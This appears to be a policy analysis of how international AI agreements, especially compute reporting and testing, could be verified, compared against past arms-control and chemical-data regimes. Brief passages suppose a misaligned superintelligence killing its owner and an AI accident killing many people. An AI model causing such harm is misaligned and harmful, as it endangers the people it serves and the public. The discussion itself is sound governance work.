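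Other researchers are studying how to get evidence from chips that neither side trusts. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether a chip's speed and memory use on set tasks can indicate how busy it is, because current chips provide little measurement data that outsiders can rely on. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether an owner could prove cryptographically that a chip is doing very little besides one permitted task, and leaves the question open.

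*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a more complete design. It uses network taps to collect evidence, then checks random samples in a facility with no outside connection. Fast but untrusted machines would repeat the work, and only a few very simple devices, for tasks such as hashing and comparing, would need strong protection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that researchers would have to learn the system's typical false alarms before anyone used it. The parties would also need to agree in advance how to investigate a doubtful result, revealing more at each step until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating. This is an administrative problem as much as an engineering one, and the older regimes found it difficult.

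### Lead times

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. The lead times in the engineering literature look very different from one another when compared with these doubling times.

| Measure | Estimated lead time | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
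| Chip counts and cameras | Almost none, once the host agrees | None |
| Near-term restrictions on training | About a year | About 2 |
| One design for a sealed processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Up to 3 to 5 |
| Operation counting in new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | 9 to 19 |

The last estimate, which Ansari takes from earlier research, is so long because engineers have to develop the feature and owners then have to replace enough of their old chips. Nobody can say what nine or more doublings would mean, and the trend may not last. Chip counters would still work as models improve, but by then training compute may be a poorer guide to what a model can do.

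The one-year estimate comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which also expects sturdier features on chips to be possible after about two years. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work despite the first restrictions, which would leave governments just enough time. The guess assumes that AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects such a speedup within a year or two. He was head of safety at CAISI until this year and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Faster research could also help the engineers who build the checks, but they would still have to manufacture and install the devices.

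The expert estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported, from two years to never, are therefore answers to several different questions. People who expect quick results tend to picture devices added to existing chips, or inspectors with generous access. The pessimists are thinking of a hostile state with physical control of the hardware. Experts also differ in their motives and aims. MIRI and the AI Futures Project want AI development to slow down, which gives them a reason to look for ways to verify a slowdown, although both have been open about the weaknesses. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will eventually try to control the speed of AI development, but he says nobody yet knows what that means in practice and calls many of the proposed mechanisms flawed.

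The UN Scientific Advisory Board would start with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify, then add verification hardware as it becomes available. A developer can begin hashing its logs now, before governments agree on who may inspect them. If it waits, hardware installed later cannot recover a reliable record of what its chips did in the meantime.

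## Proposed feasibility criteria, applied to the cases

A developer that starts hashing its logs now is betting that governments will eventually agree on who may inspect them. Several papers describe what such an agreement would need, though most cover agreements more ambitious than testing and reporting.

### Five proposals

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether its members can tell who is complying. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many sites at little cost, better algorithms quickly reduce the compute needed, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Even so, they think states could verify some agreements today, such as agreements to pool resources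 for a shared project, or to share knowledge about AI risks if the sender accepts that others may misuse it. They think rules on which computations data centres run can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Exchanging test results belongs with the easier agreements. Compute reporting falls in between, because a government can send a figure now but its partners can't yet check it.

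*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds its own. Under this proposal, a developer that exceeded a set amount of training compute would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The existing Network has no comparable authority.

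*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI promotes, is the most restrictive of the five. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's applications. The draft is designed for parties that don't trust each other, so it relies on tracking AI chips.

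In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues drew their criteria from the history of security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls. Their lessons for AI concern reliable verification, the balance of power among members, adaptation to new technology, the trade-off between transparency and security, incentives to join, and enforcement.

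Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes constraints that governments could verify, report and audit. The argument and the proposal depend on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so restraint is rational only if the payoffs are different or cheating is likely to be detected. Wagman says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint depends on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained.

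The five proposals are not independent of one another. Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote the Oxford report, and Wasil co-wrote one of the treaty drafts that Scholefield and colleagues review. The proposals also mostly concern limits on AI development. A state may fall behind if it keeps to a limit while its rival cheats. It loses much less by filing an honest report, so conditions that make sense for a limit can be too strict for a report.

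### Criteria that an agreement could fail

"Robust verification" is so vague a requirement that almost any agreement would meet it. Lawyers for the US committee that screens foreign investment are stricter, as one of its former negotiators explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and monitorable and enforceable. Its lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", which both appear in the White House accord, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

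The tests in the last column below apply the same approach to eight criteria. They come from the older regimes and the joint exercises, not the proposals.

| Question | Who proposes the criterion | A test that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measured quantity defined? | Scholefield and colleagues; the draft superintelligence agreement | Two engineers apply the text to the same training records and put the run on the same side of the threshold |
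| Do independent laboratories get the same result? | Inferred from the cases | Two institutes test one fixed model without conferring, and their scores agree within their stated uncertainties |
| Can outsiders see compliance? | Harack and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues; Martin and Kelly | In a trial, one team hides a violation and inspectors find it in time to act |
| Are secrets protected? | Harack and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues | A hostile analyst studies everything the inspectors took away and learns nothing the host meant to protect |
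| Is the administrator accepted and funded? | Scholefield and colleagues on the institution; funding inferred from the cases | A government that loses a doubtful case accepts the next result and keeps paying |
| Does domestic law compel the data? | Triolo, for incident alerts; otherwise inferred from the cases | A developer refuses to report, and its government gets the figure before the agreement's deadline |
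| Can the parties revise the method? | Scholefield and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues | Officials replace a faulty method within a year, without ratifying a new treaty |
| Do the states that matter take part? | Wasil and colleagues; the draft superintelligence agreement | Members host the developers of most of the models the rule is for |

#### Defining, repeating and revising a measurement

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* answers sceptics who often object that nobody can say what a treaty should prohibit. It cites the history of nuclear treaties, which began in 1959 with a ban on nuclear tests and waste disposal in Antarctica. States could easily define that duty because it was so narrow. The essay describes many suggested AI treaties as similarly narrow and unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. An agreement on reporting can meet the first criterion because it is also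 narrow, but it has the same limitation.

Narrow definitions work best when the parties have something physical to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two had identical first stages. Inspectors could tell them apart in closed canisters by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. No comparable instrument can measure what an AI model will do, so a definition based on behaviour also has to specify the test.

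Even for compute, where the unit is clear, the proposals set different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would start regulation at 10²¹ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list other proposals that start at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so the highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest.

A score that laboratories agree on may not show what a government should do, which weakens the case for requiring agreement. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner build a weapon. Righetti prefers tests that could persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts succeed with a model's help.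 But agreement between laboratories matters for those tests too, because if two trials gave different results, a government could choose the one it liked.

The burden of proof also affects how much disagreement the parties can tolerate. Righetti assumes that policymakers must show a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that it is safe. If two institutes disagree, the first rule lets the model through and the second holds it back, so under either rule one side gains from keeping the measurement uncertain. An agreement that does not assign the burden of proof will turn ordinary differences in scores into political disputes.

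Proposals also differ on how often to revise a threshold. Miotti and Wasil suggest a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler favour revisions as often as every couple of months. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months. Just before an annual meeting, developers would need about 2.5 times less compute than at the last one, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss models that would have crossed it a year earlier but now take 4 × 10²⁴. With a revision every two months, the drift would be at most 17 per cent. The European Commission accepts a 30 per cent error in developers' estimates, so each change would often be smaller than the error in the reports.

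Governments may object that a power to revise the agreement lets others change what they signed. The parties can restrict that power to a technical annex and let a state opt out of a change by declaring that it will not follow it, as ICAO's members do. Opt-outs are tolerable for a reporting method but would defeat the purpose of a limit.

#### Seeing in without taking secrets

The choice of threshold largely determines what outsiders can detect. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation takes about a month to perform 10²¹ FLOP, so under Miotti and Wasil's threshold inspectors would have to account for individual chips. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP in a month takes about 10,000 H100s. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group accept that training a small model on one computer may be undetectable. They write that going well beyond today's largest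 models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

This argument is weaker if developers can scatter their training across many sites, as the Oxford report assumes, but a developer cheating with fifty small sites still has to buy as many chips as one with a single large site. The researchers in Mint would go further and halt production of chips that can train new models, while allowing chips that only run approved ones. Inspectors could then watch the supply chain, where one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Violations would be much easier to see, but halting production would be among the most far-reaching commitments any government had made, and no government would accept it merely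 to check compute reports.

A developer can show inspectors every run it has declared but can't prove that there were no others. Mark Daley, in War on the Rocks, calls the monitoring of training compute "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could compel data centre owners to hand over logs. But the logs would cover only sites that had been identified. Since the parties can't remove all doubt, they should agree in advance how much they will accept, for example by requiring inspectors to find eight out of ten hidden runs above a certain size.

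Protecting secrets can make violations easier to hide, as Iraq showed when safeguards covered only declared sites. To avoid choosing between secrecy and verification, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where an agreed program could check sensitive records without exposing them. Rivals would still have to trust the building and its chips before they could trust the result. Harack and colleagues also recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, which needs no new technology but has to be decided before construction.

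#### Acceptance, law and membership

According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. An institution with power over American developers would therefore fail the test of acceptance today. An agreement can instead rely on national inspectors, as OECD members rely on each other's. But this leaves the work to national officials, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the US and Chinese governments both lack the bureaucratic structures to develop and implement AI agreements.

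Funding can compromise testers even when everyone accepts them. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) summarises the recommendations that an expert panel appointed by the state's governor made in response in November. The state would license auditors, and officials might assign them to companies. Assignment would remove the auditor's fear of losing a customer, but auditors would still depend on the industry's money because the panel also assumes that companies pay them.

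Under domestic law, both China and the United States have more authority over released models than over unreleased ones. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but only once a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express). A newer Chinese framework also asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. In the United States, officials have used export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

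MacCarthy's account suggests an objection to this criterion, because a government that can block a release can probably get a test result without a reporting law. But it has that leverage only when the company wants to release something. Relying on informal power also makes reporting slow and uncertain. The panel recommends that companies report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, but California gives them 15 days. Unless the company or its victims speak up earlier, an American official could hear about an incident two weeks after it happened, too late to warn anyone in Beijing.

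As for which states matter, Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. A contributor to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* is more hopeful, arguing that a rival has less to gain by cheating than it would with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. This would discourage cheating only if the rival believed the danger was real.

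The strongest challenge comes from people who think one country can act alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the United States may not need an agreement to regulate. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) presents Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should admit only models that have passed tests and independent audits. Either plan could reduce risk, but governments still wouldn't know what happens inside Chinese laboratories, which is what a reporting agreement is meant to reveal. Nor would controlling market access give them any power over models that a company doesn't release.

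### Five arrangements compared

| Question | Test-ban monitoring | OECD chemical data | The Network's joint tests | EU compute notification | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity defined? | Signals yes, "explosion" no | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Same result from independent laboratories? | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Untested | Nothing to compare |
| Compliance visible from outside? | Yes, except very small tests | Through inspections | No duty to check | Hardly | No |
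| Secrets protected? | Yes | Yes | Hardly tested | Yes, in law | Yes |
| Administrator accepted and funded? | Yes, provisionally | Yes | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Domestic law compels the data? | Hardly needed | Yes | Not outside the EU | Yes | No |
| Method revisable? | Operating rules yes, treaty no | Slowly | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| States that matter take part? | Mostly | Mostly | No | Not as parties | Yes |

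The first cell for the test ban is hard to fill in because the treaty bans any nuclear explosion without defining one. Governments agree on what a seismometer records, but the United States has accused Russia of tests so small that the two may disagree about whether they count as explosions. A monitoring system can therefore measure one thing well while its treaty prohibits something slightly different. An AI agreement would have the same problem if it required reporting of compute totals but prohibited "dangerous" models.

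The second cell is the difficult one for the OECD. Governments accept a foreign study because an inspected laboratory followed the guideline, and usually nobody repeats it. Two laboratories might get different results for the same chemical, and the system would accept both. That risk is reasonable when repeating the studies would kill twice as many animals. A government would find it harder to accept for a test of whether an AI model can help attack its power grid. The OECD system's membership is also only "mostly" complete, because China, the largest producer of chemicals, stayed outside it for at least its first four decades.

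The Network gets "no duty to check" on visibility because its members have promised each other almost nothing that anyone could violate. Until they promise something, such as testing every model above a certain size, it seems better to leave the question open than to count this as a pass, as some would.

EU compute notification is "untested" because there is no public example of two people independently calculating the same model's total. Both estimates for Llama 3.1 405B relied on Meta's own figures. The Commission could run the test by giving one developer's records to two outside engineers. Membership is just as hard to judge, because American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe must report, but their governments have not agreed to anything. The EU can therefore collect figures but has no agreement to exchange them with the US or Chinese government.

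The US-China channel fully protects secrets because each government chooses what to say. Meeting the criterion this way means little, so adding up the yeses in a column would be misleading. The administration cell is less certain than it looks because the governments may have made private arrangements. However, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in mid-November, people briefed on the preparations said the mechanism was not yet operating and communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

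### Which criteria are necessary

By definition, a duty is implementable only if it has a defined quantity and some accepted administration. The evidence on the other criteria comes from regimes that managed without one of them.

An agreement can work even if laboratories get different results. The 1990 protocol on nuclear tests let both countries use two methods, and the metrologists publish their differences and continue their work. But both regimes had already fixed what to compare and how to state the uncertainty. A rule for handling unequal results seems necessary, and neither the Network nor the EU has published one.

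A regime can also work without outside visibility when parties gain little by cheating. ICAO set standards for half a century before it audited states regularly, although the drawback was that states did not always report where their practices differed from those standards. The parties to the naval treaties used no inspectors and overlooked small excesses. Visibility matters much more when an undetected violation could change the balance of power.

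Universal membership helps less when other countries can detect violations from abroad. North Korea never signed the nuclear test ban, yet the monitoring network detected all six of its declared tests. An AI training run in a non-member's data centre sends out no signal that distant instruments can recognise, so other states need either the host's participation or good intelligence to learn about it.

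Governments that ran their own seismic stations had little need for laws that compel private parties. Such laws are close to necessary where companies hold the information, as the OECD and IAEA cases and the early problems with ozone reporting all suggest. A company can provide the information voluntarily, but then the agreement lasts only while the company remains willing.

AI tests probably need to be easy to revise because AI models keep changing. The OECD took two decades to drop an outdated toxicity test, but it didn't need easy revision because chemicals stay the same. Revising the way developers count training compute is less urgent, because arithmetic operations stay the same however training methods change.

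Every inspection regime that worked in the earlier cases protected secrets. This may reflect which regimes survive, but there is also a strong reason to expect it, because governments keep out inspectors they expect to spy on them.

### Whether verification has to come first

People who accept all eight criteria still disagree about when verification must be ready. Some want it in place before anyone signs, while others would start with a modest agreement and let the parties build verification under it.

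The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues for talking to China without signing anything. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that bound the honest parties and gave cheats an advantage. The convention is a strong example because it had no inspectors while the Soviet programme grew, and it still has none fifty years later. The naval treaty is a weaker example because the United States also exceeded its limits.

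Jeremie Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI with his brother Edouard, tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect the two presidents to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people, but say the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist today. On this view, governments should build the tools now because they won't have time in a crisis. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, does propose a treaty, and it also says that the treaty's stability relies on the ability to verify compliance.

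Under Miotti and Wasil's draft, states would first accept the compute cap and promise to develop the means of enforcing it. They would then negotiate in good faith about an organisation to enforce it and update the thresholds. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows the risk of leaving verification until later. It made the exchange of calibration data conditional on ratification, which the United States put off until 1990, partly because of doubts about measurements that the data could have improved.

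Other proposals are much smaller than a treaty. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* judges the planned US-China channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. Such measures don't need verification because they don't restrain anyone. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* would start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests a model in which governments negotiate only the time and place for announcing a restraint that each already favours.

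Parallel announcements are easy to make and keep, but they don't create any means of verification. After the Shenzhen summit, the two governments said that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they still have to decide which operations count and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A modest agreement leads to verification only if it gives someone technical work to do. The seismologists had such work in Geneva for almost two decades before talks on the test ban began.

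Much of the dispute disappears once the duties are separated. Suppose an agreement is worth b to an honest state if the other side complies, and the honest state loses h if the other side cheats undetected, which happens with probability q. If staying outside is worth zero, the honest state gains by signing when

q < b/(b + h)

For an exchange of compute reports, h may be small, because a state gives up little by reporting honestly. With b = 1 and h = 0.25, a state should sign if the chance of undetected cheating is below 80 per cent. For a limit on training, falling behind could be very damaging. If b is still 1 but h = 9, the chance of undetected cheating must be below 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how R Street can be right about limits while the advocates of small steps are right about reporting.

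The calculation leaves out two risks of starting small. A government may present a weak agreement as a solution and lose interest in a stronger one, and false reports may give the other side unjustified confidence. Starting with verification is also risky, because engineers may build tools that no government has promised to allow. The test-ban network has worked for years, but the right to inspect remains unavailable.

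Several authors would therefore run both at once. Harack and colleagues list gradual implementation as a best practice. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, recommend using the US-China dialogue to prepare both verification measures and joint guidelines, and want national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together. They accept only measures that would be cheap or clearly useful even if the risks of automated AI research turn out to be small. A joint trial on a training run of known size would probably qualify. Each side would estimate the run's total compute by its own method before seeing the answer, as the Americans and Soviets did with two nuclear explosions in 1988, and neither would have to agree to any limits.
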